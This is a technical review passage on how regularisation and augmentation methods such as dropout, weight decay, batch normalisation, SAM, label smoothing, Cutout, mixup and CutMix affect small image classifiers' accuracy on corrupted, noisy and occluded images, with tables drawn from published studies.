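Tang and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV3-x1.4 with and without dropout. Dropout had no consistent effect on their robustness to corruptions or to changes in image decoding and resizing. But it raised the ImageNet-C score of ViT-B/16, a transformer with about 86 million parameters, from 29.9 to 40.5. A transformer of that size probably overfits badly when trained on ImageNet with only basic augmentation, so dropout can help it much more than it can help a MobileNet.

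### Early stopping

With early stopping, the developer measures the loss on the validation images after each epoch, saves the parameters if the loss is the lowest so far, and ends training after several epochs without improvement.

Early stopping acts much like weight decay. Suppose a squared loss has curvature $c$ in some direction. The larger $c$ is, the more strongly the training images determine the best value in that direction. Starting from zero, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ covers a fraction $1-(1-\eta c)^t$ of the distance to the best value in $t$ steps. Training to the end with weight decay of strength $\lambda$ covers a fraction $c/(c+\lambda)$.

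| Curvature $c$ | Early stopping, $\eta=0.1$, 20 steps | Weight decay, $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.8% | 66.7% |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Both methods keep most of what the network learns from strong, common patterns and suppress what it learns from weak ones. This helps if the weak patterns are accidents of the training set, but does harm if the strong pattern is a shortcut, like the backgrounds in the Waterbirds experiment of Sagawa and colleagues.

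Early stopping doesn't reduce a small network's capacity, but it can end training too soon. The metric it monitors affects when training stops. In the CIFAR-10 run by Erkek and colleagues, the lowest validation loss came about two epochs before the highest validation accuracy. Early stopping is of little use when a network is underfitting, because validation loss may still be falling when the planned training ends.

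### Batch normalisation

A batch-normalisation layer standardises each channel. During training it calculates the channel's mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$ over the current batch of images and outputs

$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned parameters. This mainly makes training faster and more stable. It also regularises a little, because the output for one image depends on which other images happen to be in the batch, and this adds some randomness. For this reason, Hernández-García and König list batch normalisation among the techniques that reduce overfitting although nobody designed them to do so.

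A phone often classifies one image at a time, so it has no batch to average over. The batch normalisation layer therefore keeps running averages of the mean and variance during training and uses them afterwards. Because these averages describe the training images, they can be wrong for shifted ones.

Suppose a channel's stored mean is 10 and its stored standard deviation is 4. An input of 14 becomes $(14-10)/4=+1$, a clear sign that the channel's pattern is present. If a dirty lens halves the contrast and every value in the channel halves too, the same pattern gives an input of 7, which becomes $(7-10)/4=-0.75$. The next step sets negative values to zero, so the pattern disappears. Recalculating the statistics on images from the dirty lens gives a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the input becomes $(7-5)/2=+1$ again.

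Noise is harder to correct. If it raises a channel's standard deviation from 1.0 to 1.5 around a mean of zero, setting the negative values to zero leaves an average of 0.60 instead of 0.40, assuming a normal distribution, so the next layer receives the wrong mean. New normalisation statistics correct the mean and the spread, but they can't separate the noise from the pattern.

The gain can still be large. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) recalculated the batch normalisation statistics of a ResNet-50 on unlabelled corrupted images, which reduced its mean corruption error from 76.7% to 62.2% without changing the learned parameters. The gain for a small network could differ.

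Re-estimation needs a reasonable number of recent images that share the same shift, and they should contain a typical mix of classes. If a roadside camera records only trucks for an hour, the new mean reflects the features of trucks, and subtracting it removes part of the evidence that the images show trucks. A common compromise is a weighted average of the stored statistics and the new ones.

To save computation in small networks, engineers often merge each batch-normalisation layer into the convolution before it, which gives weights $\gamma w/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$ and an adjusted bias. The merged network no longer has separate means and variances to update, so a developer who wants to re-estimate them in the field has to leave the layers unmerged or recalculate the merged weights each time.

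### Weight averaging and sharpness-aware minimisation

Near the end of training, the parameters move around a good solution instead of settling exactly on it. Weight averaging uses the average of the positions they pass through. In one common form, the average $\bar\theta$ is updated at every step by

$$\bar\theta_t=d\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-d)\,\theta_t$$

The averaged network is the same size as the original, and averaging adds almost no computation. Any stored batch-normalisation statistics were computed with the unaveraged parameters, so the developer may need to recalculate them on the training images.

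Tang and colleagues used $d=0.9999$, which averages over roughly the last 10,000 steps, or about four epochs of ImageNet with batches of 512. Averaging slightly lowered the robustness of their CNNs to natural distortions. Their schedule reduced the learning rate to about 0.4% of its peak by epoch 96 of 100, so the parameters barely moved during the last four epochs and there was little to average. A constant learning rate near the end could have given a different result. Averaging helped against some adversarial attacks, and raised the score of RegNetX-3200M from 19.6 to 24.2 under one of them.

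Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues proposed in 2020, looks for flat regions of the loss directly. Each step has two parts. It first moves the parameters a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and then applies the gradient from that point to the original parameters:

$$\varepsilon=\rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t+\varepsilon)$$

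This requires two gradient calculations per step, which roughly doubles the cost of training but not of using the network.

Near a minimum with curvature $c$, moving the weights by $\rho$ raises the loss by $c\rho^2/2$. With $\rho=0.1$, the increase is 0.5 where $c=100$ and 0.005 where $c=1$. SAM therefore favours the flatter of two minima with the same training loss.

Flatness might also help with noisy images. In the first layer, pixel noise $\delta$ changes an output by $w^\top\delta$, and a weight change $\varepsilon$ changes it by $\varepsilon^\top x$. For any single image, some weight change has the same effect as the noise, so a network that tolerates small weight changes should tolerate some noise too. The comparison is imperfect because the same weight change applies to every image, while noise differs from image to image.

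### Paired trainings on ImageNet

Tang and colleagues' results on dropout and weight averaging come from a larger set of experiments, in which they trained the same network with and without one technique and kept the other settings the same. For most techniques, the CNNs were ResNet-50, RegNetX-3200M, ShuffleNetV2-x2.0 and MobileNetV3-x1.4. Even the last two have more than 5 million parameters, as does EfficientNet-B0 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so none of these networks is small by the definition used here.

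The table gives the results for CNNs. "Natural distortions" covers ImageNet-C and three other datasets. "Decoding and resizing" refers to ImageNet-S, where a robust network has nearly the same accuracy whichever software prepares the image.

| Technique | CNNs tested | Natural distortions | Decoding and resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV3-x1.4 | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |
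| Label smoothing | The usual four | Small effect | Small effect |
| Weight averaging | The usual four | Slightly worse | No clear finding |
| Mixup | The usual four | Better in most cases | Better |
| AugMix | The usual four | Better in most cases | Worse |
| First training on the larger ImageNet-21K | ResNet-50 | Better | Worse |
| Training on adversarial images | The usual four | Worse on ImageNet-C, better on ImageNet-P | Worse |
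| AdamW instead of SGD | The usual four | Better for the two mobile networks, mostly worse for the two others | Same pattern |

Distillation from ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 had no evident effect on robustness.

Mixup and AugMix both change the training images, but they had opposite effects on sensitivity to decoding and resizing. A developer who tested only on ImageNet-C would see AugMix as a clear improvement, because it raised ResNet-50's score there from 41.4 to 44.3.

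Training on adversarial images reduced clean accuracy the most, lowering ResNet-50's from 76.3% to 57.8%. It also made the model less robust to common corruptions, so protection against deliberately computed changes doesn't guarantee protection against fog or noise.

Changing the optimiser produced the largest gain for a mobile network. When Tang and colleagues replaced SGD with AdamW, the clean accuracy of MobileNetV3-x1.4 rose from 69.2% to 73.6%, and its ImageNet-C score from 30.2 to 36.5. ShuffleNetV2-x2.0 also improved on clean images and on all types of noise. They recommend AdamW for lightweight networks in general, including MobileNetV2, although they did not include it in this comparison.

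Better fitting is a more likely explanation for this result than regularisation, even though AdamW includes a form of weight decay. Regularisation usually raises clean accuracy but lowers training accuracy somewhat, whereas a better optimiser raises both. The paper gives no training accuracies for these runs, but other evidence also suggests better fitting.

One clue is that weight decay may have regularised the AdamW runs less than the SGD runs. The SGD runs used a decay of 0.0001 and a peak learning rate of 0.4, which together shrink the parameters by 0.004% per step, or about 0.04% once momentum is included. The AdamW runs had a peak learning rate of 0.0005. The paper doesn't give their decay, but if it was 0.05, the value used for the transformers, the shrinkage was only 0.0025% per step.

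The differences between networks also fit this explanation. MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2 became more robust, while ResNet-50 and RegNetX mostly became less robust. Networks with little capacity often underfit ImageNet, and the results for NetAug and NetBooster show that ordinary training leaves some of their capacity unused. An optimiser that handles each parameter separately may make use of some of that capacity. A fair check would be to tune the learning rate and weight decay for both optimisers and compare training accuracy.

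Most of the AdamW network's 6.3-point gain over the SGD network on corrupted images seems to come from higher clean accuracy, though the camera's user benefits from the whole gain. If the ImageNet-C scores are average accuracies, as they appear to be, corruption divided the SGD network's odds of a correct answer by 5.2. Dividing the AdamW network's odds on clean images by the same number gives an expected accuracy of 34.9%, and the actual figure is 36.5%. By this estimate, better clean accuracy explains about 4.7 of the 6.3 points, and the other 1.6 could be a specific gain in robustness or an error in the estimate.

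### Replacing weight decay and dropout with augmentation

If small networks often underfit, it may be better to avoid remedies that restrict them. Hernández-García and König argue for avoiding such remedies. They use "explicit regularisation" for techniques designed only to limit a network's effective capacity, such as weight decay and dropout. They consider data augmentation different because it uses knowledge about images (a flipped truck is still a truck) to supply more training examples.

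They compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Two of the three CIFAR networks, All-CNN (1.3 million parameters) and a DenseNet (0.8 million), were small. The third, a wide ResNet, had about 36.5 million. Light augmentation consisted of flips and shifts of up to 10% of the image size. Heavier augmentation added rotation, scaling, shearing and changes in contrast and brightness. The table gives the average improvement over the same network trained with no remedy, and the standard deviation across networks and datasets.

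| Remedies | Average improvement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay and dropout | 3.02% | 1.65 |
| Light augmentation | 8.46% | 3.80 |
| Light augmentation, weight decay and dropout | 7.88% | 2.60 |
| Heavier augmentation | 8.68% | 4.69 |
| Heavier augmentation, weight decay and dropout | 7.92% | 4.03 |

These are relative improvements, so a 3% improvement on a baseline of 80% is roughly 2.5 percentage points. Light augmentation alone helped much more than weight decay and dropout together, and adding them to light augmentation brought no further gain on average.

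The evidence that they do harm is weaker. With light augmentation, removing weight decay and dropout raised accuracy in four of eight cases, as expected by chance if they made no difference. The difference between 8.46% and 7.88% is also small compared with the variation between cases. The averages for weight decay and dropout exclude the wide ResNet on ImageNet, where these remedies lowered accuracy by 6.22% compared with no remedy. Including it would make the remedies look worse.

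Hernández-García and König also reduced the number of training images. The networks with weight decay and dropout then lost more accuracy than those with augmentation alone. This seems to conflict with Brigato and Iocchi, who found that dropout helped small CNNs when images were scarce. A likely reason is that Hernández-García and König kept the weight decay and dropout strengths that the networks' designers had chosen for the full datasets, which may not suit smaller ones. Augmentation therefore has a practical advantage, because a developer who changes the size of the dataset would have to tune weight decay and dropout again.

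All of these figures are accuracies on uncorrupted images. The heavier augmentation changes contrast and brightness in ways similar to two of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, so it could help on that benchmark for a reason that doesn't apply to weight decay or dropout.

### A sweep of small networks on noisy images

The study closest to this report's question is *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026), which varied dropout and weight decay in small networks and tested the networks on corrupted images. They were a three-layer CNN, a ResNetV2-32 and several versions of Network in Network, an older CNN design. The usual CIFAR version of a 32-layer ResNet has about half a million parameters.

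They trained each network for 100 epochs on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, using many combinations of settings. Dropout was either 0 or 0.5, and weight decay ranged from 0 to 0.0005. They also varied the optimiser (SGD, RMSProp or Adam), learning rate, batch size, random seed, and the depth and width of Network in Network. The test sets were CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P, which contains a sequence of slightly altered copies of each test image.

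The main comparisons between the two test sets use Gaussian noise, with CIFAR-10-P at severity 3. The results are therefore stronger evidence about noise than about fog, blur or other corruptions.

Nakai and colleagues tested which measurements on clean data predict the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. They compared runs that differed in only one setting and checked whether the run with the higher measurement also had the larger gap. A measurement scores +1 if this is always true, −1 if the opposite is always true and 0 if there is no relationship. The table shows average scores for several kinds of measurement on CIFAR-10-C.

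| Kind of measurement | Three-layer CNN | ResNetV2-32 | Network in Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (whether confidence matches accuracy) | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.355 |
| Size and variability of gradients | 0.043 | 0.108 | 0.237 |
| Sharpness of the loss | 0.034 | 0.101 | 0.172 |
| Information criteria (penalties for complexity) | 0.026 | 0.062 | 0.133 |
| Parameter norms and margins | 0.002 | 0.029 | −0.037 |
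| Network size and output statistics | 0.000 | 0.016 | −0.113 |

If there are no ties, a score of 0.355 means that the orders agree in about 68% of comparisons, and a score of 0.044 means about 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. For the three-layer CNN, no kind of measurement predicted the gap on CIFAR-10-C well. The scores on CIFAR-10-P were higher, but only 0.153 for calibration and 0.110 for sharpness.

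Some measurements that barely predict the clean generalisation gap are better at predicting the shifted one. The norm of the input gradient, for example, measures how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in the pixels. Averaged over the three networks, it scored −0.03 for the clean gap and +0.18 for CIFAR-10-C. This fits the earlier calculation, in which pixel noise adds a penalty on this sensitivity.

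Sharpness is less dependable. Its score for shift degradation on CIFAR-10-C was +0.30 for Network in Network but −0.06 for ResNetV2-32. A developer therefore can't assume that a flatter network will lose less accuracy under noise. None of the runs used sharpness-aware minimisation, so the study doesn't show whether training for flatness helps.

Nakai and colleagues then used each measurement to choose one run from a set of finished runs. They scored each choice by its normalised regret, which is 0 for the run with the smallest training-to-shifted gap in the set and 1 for the run with the largest. For example, if the gaps range from 30 to 50 points, choosing a run with a gap of 33 gives a regret of 0.15. They averaged each measurement's regret over 26 sets.

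| Rule for choosing a run | Mean regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest sharpness, scaled by distance from the starting parameters | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 |
| Lowest input-gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 |
| Lowest sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097–0.196 |
| Highest clean validation accuracy | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 |
| Lowest training loss | 0.195 | 0.122–0.275 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 |
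| Lowest clean validation loss | 0.435 | 0.302–0.573 |

Selecting finished runs by clean validation accuracy worked much better than choosing at random, and its interval overlaps with those of the three best rules. Selecting by clean validation loss worked no better than choosing at random. Early stopping often relies on validation loss, so this is a reason to monitor accuracy too, although the experiment did not compare epochs within a run.

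Nakai and colleagues warn that choosing the smallest gap can favour a network that does worse on both training and shifted images. The warning applies fully to the scores in the earlier table, but it matters much less for the regrets, because only runs with a training loss of at most 0.01 were eligible. A misclassified image adds at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$ to the summed loss, since the network gave the correct class a probability of 0.5 or less. At most $0.01/0.69$, or about 1.4%, of the training images can therefore be misclassified. With training accuracy between 98.6% and 100%, the gap is within 1.4 points of the error on shifted images, so choosing a small gap is nearly the same as choosing high shifted accuracy.

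The restriction excludes every network that underfits, so readers can't use the ranking to choose between runs of a network too small to fit its training images. The researchers also didn't set the threshold in advance, and some of their comparisons change without the threshold.

The study ranks measurements and doesn't compare shifted accuracy at different settings of dropout or weight decay. Its detailed tables do allow an inference about weight decay. They include scores for the parameter norm in comparisons where only the weight decay changed:

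| Network | Clean generalisation gap | Training-to-shifted gap, CIFAR-10-C | Shift degradation, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network in Network | +0.30 | −0.31 | −0.54 |
| ResNetV2-32 | +0.38 | −0.20 | −0.28 |
| Average of all three networks | +0.29 | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Stronger weight decay normally gives a smaller norm. If it did so here, stronger decay tended to narrow the clean generalisation gap (positive scores) and widen both shifted gaps (negative scores). The averages imply a much weaker effect on the three-layer CNN, with scores of about −0.03 and −0.06 in the last two columns.

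If the gap between training accuracy and shifted accuracy widens, shifted accuracy must have fallen unless training accuracy rose. Stronger weight decay rarely raises training accuracy, and the scores for training loss suggest the loss went up. So in these runs, stronger decay probably made the two larger designs worse on noisy images more often than it made them better, even though it reduced overfitting on clean ones. Nakai and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and the scores show only how often accuracy rose or fell, not by how much.

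The linear theory predicts the opposite for noise. Batch normalisation could be part of the reason, since it breaks the link between small weights and low sensitivity to the pixels. Tabulating the same runs' accuracy on the noisy images for each setting of weight decay and dropout could settle the matter.

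## Label smoothing, erased patches and mixed images

Label smoothing changes the training labels, Cutout and Random Erasing change the training images, and mixup and CutMix change both, whereas weight decay and dropout act on the network. Changing the training data in these ways often raises accuracy on clean images, but its effects on noisy, blurred or partly hidden images vary widely, and it sometimes lowers accuracy on them.

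### Label smoothing

Ordinary training gives the correct class a target of 1 and every other class a target of 0. The network's probabilities never quite reach 1, so it can always lower the loss a little by making its scores more extreme. Label smoothing removes this incentive by spreading a share $\alpha$ of the target evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$t_k=(1-\alpha)\,y_k+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $y_k$ is the ordinary target and $t_k$ the smoothed one. With ten classes and $\alpha=0.1$, a photograph of a frog has a target of 0.91 for "frog" and 0.01 for each other class. The loss is lowest when the frog score is $\ln(0.91/0.01)\approx4.5$ above each of the others, and widening the gap further increases the loss.

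Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, show that smoothing adds this term to the loss:

$$\alpha\Big(s_{\text{correct}}-\frac1K\sum_k s_k\Big)$$

where $s_k$ is the network's score for class $k$. The term restrains the score of the correct class, even when the network has wrongly given another class a higher score. Zhou and colleagues call this error amplification, which makes it sound worse than it is. Suppose the network gives the frog photograph a probability of 0.2 for "frog" and 0.7 for "truck". The gradient for each score is the probability minus the target, so ordinary training pushes the frog score up with a strength of 0.80, and smoothed training with 0.71. Smoothing weakens the correction but does not reverse it. In their own test on a transformer, full label smoothing raised ImageNet accuracy from 74.21% to 75.91%, and a version without error amplification reached 75.98%,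 which is hardly different.

Label smoothing raised MobileNetV2's clean accuracy from 68.06% to 69.65% on CIFAR-100, but only from 71.40% to 71.61% on ImageNet, with standard deviations of about 0.1 points. A smaller gain on ImageNet would be expected if the network overfits little there.

Smoothing also affects calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. To measure it, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and average the gaps:

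$$\text{expected calibration error}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions. If a network is 90% confident about 100 images and gets 70 of them right, that bin has a gap of 20 points. On CIFAR-10-C, Zhou and colleagues found that smoothing lowered the calibration error of a ResNet-50 from 26.0% to 15.8%. It did not lower the classification error, which was 35.4% without smoothing and 35.9% with it. The network made about as many mistakes as before but was less sure of them.

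### Cutout and Random Erasing

Cutout blacks out a square at a random position and leaves the label alone:

$$\tilde x=M\odot x,\qquad \tilde y=y$$

The mask $M$ is 0 inside the square and 1 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A 16×16 square erases a quarter of a CIFAR image. A truck with a black square over its cab keeps the label "truck" with a target of 1.

Random Erasing uses a rectangle of random size and proportions, and can fill it with random values $n$ instead of black:

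$$\tilde x=M\odot x+(1-M)\odot n,\qquad \tilde y=y$$

A rectangle of 8×20 pixels would replace about 16% of a CIFAR image of a frog with coloured speckle, and the label would still be "frog". A weakness of both methods is that a large patch can cover the whole frog, so the network is trained to label the background as "frog".

### Mixup and CutMix

Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions:

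$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

With $\lambda=0.7$, a pixel with brightness 200 in a frog photograph and 100 in a truck photograph becomes 170, and the label becomes 0.7 frog and 0.3 truck. Training draws $\lambda$ from a Beta($\alpha,\alpha$) distribution, which makes every value from 0 to 1 equally likely when $\alpha=1$. When $\alpha=0.2$, one of the two photographs has a weight above 0.9 about two-thirds of the time, so the other is faint in most blends.

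Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) explain *mixup* as a way to make the network's output change steadily between training images instead of jumping. After mixup training, they measured smaller input gradients between CIFAR-10 images. This could help with noise, but the link is weak because mixup flattens the output along lines between training images, and random noise rarely points along such a line.

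Blending the labels was essential to mixup's benefit. Mixup lowered a ResNet-18's CIFAR-10 error from 5.18% to 4.24%. When Zhang and colleagues blended the images but used only the dominant image's label, the error was 5.17%.

Mixup may not help small networks. "mixup: Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization" reports that a large $\alpha$ caused underfitting on ImageNet, and that larger networks and longer training gained more from mixup. On a set of spoken commands classified from spectrograms, mixup with $\alpha=0.2$ lowered the error of the larger network, VGG-11, from 4.6% to 3.4% but raised that of the smaller one, LeNet, from 10.3% to 11.3%.

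CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, define it as

$$\tilde x=M\odot x_A+(1-M)\odot x_B,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_A+(1-\lambda)y_B$$

The rectangle's sides are $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times those of the image, so it covers a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the image. With $\lambda=0.75$, a 16×16 piece of a truck photograph replaces part of a 32×32 frog photograph, and the label is 0.75 frog and 0.25 truck. The label depends only on the area, so a patch of empty sky from the truck photograph changes it as much as a patch that shows a wheel.

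CutMix raised clean accuracy in two fairly small networks on CIFAR-100. The error of a ResNet-110 with 1.1 million parameters fell from 23.14% to 20.11%, and that of a PyramidNet-110 with 1.7 million fell from 19.85% to 17.97%. But CutMix lowered the accuracy of the 40,000-parameter ThriftyNet that Coiffier and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. The studies differ in dataset and design, but a network with a million parameters evidently can have enough capacity to benefit from this kind of regularisation on a dataset of 50,000 images.

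### Large networks on corrupted CIFAR-100 images

*An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods* (Chun, Oh and colleagues, 2019), a workshop paper, is an early comparison of these remedies under shift. It is mainly of historical interest for small networks, because its CIFAR-100 experiments used PyramidNet-200, which has 26.8 million parameters. Chun and colleagues trained this network for 300 epochs with random crops and flips, plus one or more remedies. One of these, ShakeDrop, adds random noise to the values inside the network during training.

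All values in the table are percentages, and lower is better. "Corrupted" is the average error over 15 common corruptions at five severities. "Occluded" is the error on images with a black square half as wide as the image in the centre. The calibration error is for clean images.

| Added remedy | Clean | Corrupted | Occluded | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.45 | 45.11 | 72.19 | 8.00 |
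| Label smoothing | 16.73 | 46.50 | 74.40 | 2.51 |
| ShakeDrop | 15.08 | 44.37 | 78.69 | 8.01 |
| Cutout | 16.53 | 51.65 | 27.00 | 7.67 |
| Mixup | 15.63 | 42.81 | 56.80 | 7.89 |
| CutMix | 14.23 | 49.83 | 32.16 | 4.92 |
| Gaussian noise | 19.49 | 42.01 | 73.23 | 9.79 |
| Mixup, label smoothing | 15.91 | 42.20 | 57.60 | 15.20 |
| CutMix, ShakeDrop | 13.81 | 43.36 | 35.83 | 2.46 |
| Cutout, ShakeDrop, label smoothing | 13.49 | 43.86 | 26.33 | 1.45 |
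| Mixup, ShakeDrop, label smoothing | 14.79 | 40.32 | 56.76 | 15.85 |

Among the six single remedies, CutMix ranks first on clean images but second to last on corrupted ones, where Gaussian noise ranks first despite being last on clean images. A developer who chose by clean error would therefore pick CutMix, even though it misclassifies 4.7 more corrupted images in every hundred than the network with no added remedy.

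Gaussian noise has an unfair advantage here, since it is also one of the 15 test corruptions. Errors for the four groups of corruptions show how narrow its benefit was:

| Added remedy | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.62 | 46.77 | 30.66 | 38.65 |
| Gaussian noise | 54.63 | 48.42 | 31.54 | 38.48 |
| Cutout | 89.77 | 51.40 | 34.24 | 43.20 |

Training on noise improved results on noise by 20 points, barely changed them on digital corruptions, and made them slightly worse on blur and weather. Cutout made results worse in all four groups, most of all on noise, where the network misclassified nine in ten images.

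Adding ShakeDrop avoided the damage from CutMix, at least in a network this large. The combination lowered corrupted error from 49.83% with CutMix alone to 43.36%, below the error with no remedy, and also improved clean accuracy. ShakeDrop had a much smaller effect on its own. Combining mixup, ShakeDrop and label smoothing gave the lowest corrupted error in the study, 40.32%.

Occlusion reverses much of the ranking. Cutout lowered the error from 72.19% to 27.00%, though the test favours it because its training holes are also black squares, usually the same 16×16 size. CutMix did nearly as well without any black squares in training, so the similarity between training and test can't be the whole explanation. Yun and colleagues found the same on ImageNet, where they varied the hole size and also tried covering the border instead of the centre. Mixup helped only moderately under occlusion, and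 ShakeDrop raised the error.

Label smoothing alone cut the calibration error from 8.00% to 2.51%, but label smoothing and mixup together nearly doubled it. Chun and colleagues attribute this to softening the labels twice, which makes the network underconfident. They also tested how well the network's confidence could separate CIFAR-100 images from unrelated ones, such as pure noise or photographs from other datasets. CutMix lowered the error on this test from 18.05% to 10.95%, while mixup raised it to 39.09%. A remedy can therefore help a network classify foggy photographs but make its confidence less reliable for detecting images that belong to none of its classes.

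The paper doesn't report how much its results varied between runs. Yun and colleagues, from the same laboratory, reported a clean error of 14.47% for the same network with CutMix, averaged over three runs, compared with 14.23% here. Differences of a few tenths of a point in the table therefore mean little, but those of several points for CutMix and Cutout are much harder to attribute to chance.

### The same remedies on ImageNet

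Chun and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with ResNet-50 (25.6 million parameters). The mCE and the four columns for groups of corruptions show error relative to AlexNet's.

| Added remedy | Clean error | Occluded error | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.68 | 46.01 | 78.58 | 86.63 | 64.99 | 80.24 | 77.55 |
| Label smoothing | 22.31 | 44.35 | 77.08 | 82.30 | 61.72 | 77.33 | 74.44 |
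| ShakeDrop | 22.03 | 42.98 | 76.13 | 83.42 | 61.56 | 78.69 | 74.87 |
| Cutout | 22.93 | 29.72 | 79.94 | 85.37 | 65.34 | 81.87 | 78.01 |
| Mixup | 22.58 | 44.20 | 73.09 | 81.49 | 58.83 | 74.42 | 71.88 |
| CutMix | 21.60 | 30.09 | 80.88 | 84.87 | 64.11 | 83.95 | 78.29 |
| Mixup, label smoothing | 22.41 | 42.31 | 65.36 | 82.95 | 53.37 | 73.94 | 69.14 |
| CutMix, ShakeDrop | 21.60 | 31.28 | 77.06 | 84.18 | 61.04 | 77.07 | 74.69 |

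The paper's caption calls the four group columns ordinary error rates, but the arithmetic shows otherwise. Noise has three corruptions and the other groups have four each, so for the network with no added remedy the weighted average is

$$\frac{3(78.58)+4(86.63+64.99+80.24)}{15}=77.55$$

which is exactly the published mCE. AlexNet misclassifies about 77% of the weather images, so a value of 64.99 means an actual error of about 50%. The paper's overall average across all tests has little meaning, because it combines these relative values with ordinary error rates.

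CutMix again had the best clean error but a slightly worse mCE than no remedy. It did a little better on blur and weather, but worse by a larger margin on noise and digital corruptions. Mixup improved all four groups, by 5.5 points on noise and about 5.1 on blur. Label smoothing also lowered the mCE, by 3.1 points, although it had raised the corrupted error on CIFAR-100. In both cases, its corrupted error moved in the same direction as its clean error.

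Comparisons between papers need more caution than comparisons within this table. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reported an mCE of 80.6% for its own ResNet-50 with standard training, about 3 points worse than the one in this table. A different training recipe can therefore affect mCE as much as label smoothing does.

### Networks with about a million parameters

Hendrycks and colleagues also provide more direct evidence about small networks. They compared their augmentation method with older ones on four CIFAR networks, three of them small by the definition used here. AllConvNet, a plain stack of convolutional layers, has about 1 million parameters, the DenseNet about 0.8 million and the Wide ResNet about 2.2 million. The fourth, ResNeXt-29, is larger. All four were trained with random crops and flips. Each table cell gives the error on clean CIFAR-10 images, then on CIFAR-10-C.

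| Network | No added remedy | Cutout | CutMix | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 6.1% / 30.8% | 6.1% / 32.9% | 6.4% / 31.3% | 6.3% / 24.6% |
| DenseNet | 5.8% / 30.7% | 4.8% / 32.1% | 5.3% / 33.5% | 5.5% / 24.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 5.2% / 26.9% | 4.4% / 26.8% | 4.6% / 27.1% | 4.9% / 22.3% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 4.3% / 27.5% | 4.4% / 28.9% | 3.9% / 29.5% | 4.2% / 22.6% |

The mismatch between clean and corrupted error is clearest in the DenseNet. Cutout lowered its clean error by 1.0 points but raised its corrupted error by 1.4, and CutMix lowered clean error by 0.5 points but raised corrupted error by 2.8. In AllConvNet, Mixup slightly raised clean error but cut corrupted error by about a fifth. A developer who looked only at clean images would probably discard it.

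On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, Cutout again raised the error of all four networks, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. CutMix slightly lowered the error of the three small networks, and mixup lowered the error of all four by 2.0 to 3.9 points. Mixup's benefit is therefore the most consistent result, while the harm from CutMix depends on the dataset and the network.

Part of mixup's advantage could come from weaker weight decay. Hendrycks and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0001 with mixup and 0.0005 with everything else, because earlier work had found these values suitable. Nakai and colleagues' published scores suggest that stronger weight decay may make some small networks worse on noisy images. Training the same networks without mixup, but with a weight decay of 0.0001, would separate the two effects.

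Mixup also raised AllConvNet's calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 5.4% to 12.6%, but lowered it on corrupted images from 21.2% to 9.7%, on a measure similar to the one above. This is probably because blended labels make the network less confident overall. The lower confidence is too cautious for clean images but about right for corrupted ones, which the network often misclassifies. CutMix lowered both errors, to 3.1% on clean images and 15.4% on corrupted ones.

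None of these networks is a mobile design. Tang and colleagues tested mixup and label smoothing on mobile designs, but only on widened versions that exceeded the size limit for small networks. Neither study tested Cutout or CutMix on a MobileNet or ShuffleNet, so applying the results above to those designs is an extrapolation.

### Why patches help with occlusion and can hurt with noise

Erasing patches helps with occlusion because the network learns to use more parts of an object. If a patch often covers a dog's head, the network can lower its training loss by also recognising the legs and belly, which it can still use when a fence hides the head. Yun and colleagues mapped which parts of an image contributed most to a ResNet-50's prediction, and found that the network trained with Cutout used a Saint Bernard's belly as well as more distinctive parts.

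The harm on noisy images is harder to explain. Erasing or replacing patches may make the network rely more on fine texture. A hole that covers a quarter of the image will often hide a small feature, such as an eye, but rarely all of the fur. Training would then favour the fur, much as dropout favours evidence from many units, and noise destroys this kind of detail. The poor results of CutMix on digital corruptions, which include pixelation and JPEG compression, fit this explanation. But blur also removes fine texture, and CutMix slightly improved results on blurred ImageNet photographs, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

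Cutout and CutMix also differ from mixup in leaving every pixel outside the patch unchanged, so the network doesn't learn from their training images to tolerate small changes across the whole picture. Mixup alters almost every pixel, and the network has to recognise, for example, a frog with a faint truck blended over it. This may be why mixup helps with noise and the patch methods don't, but it doesn't explain why the patch methods can be worse than no remedy.

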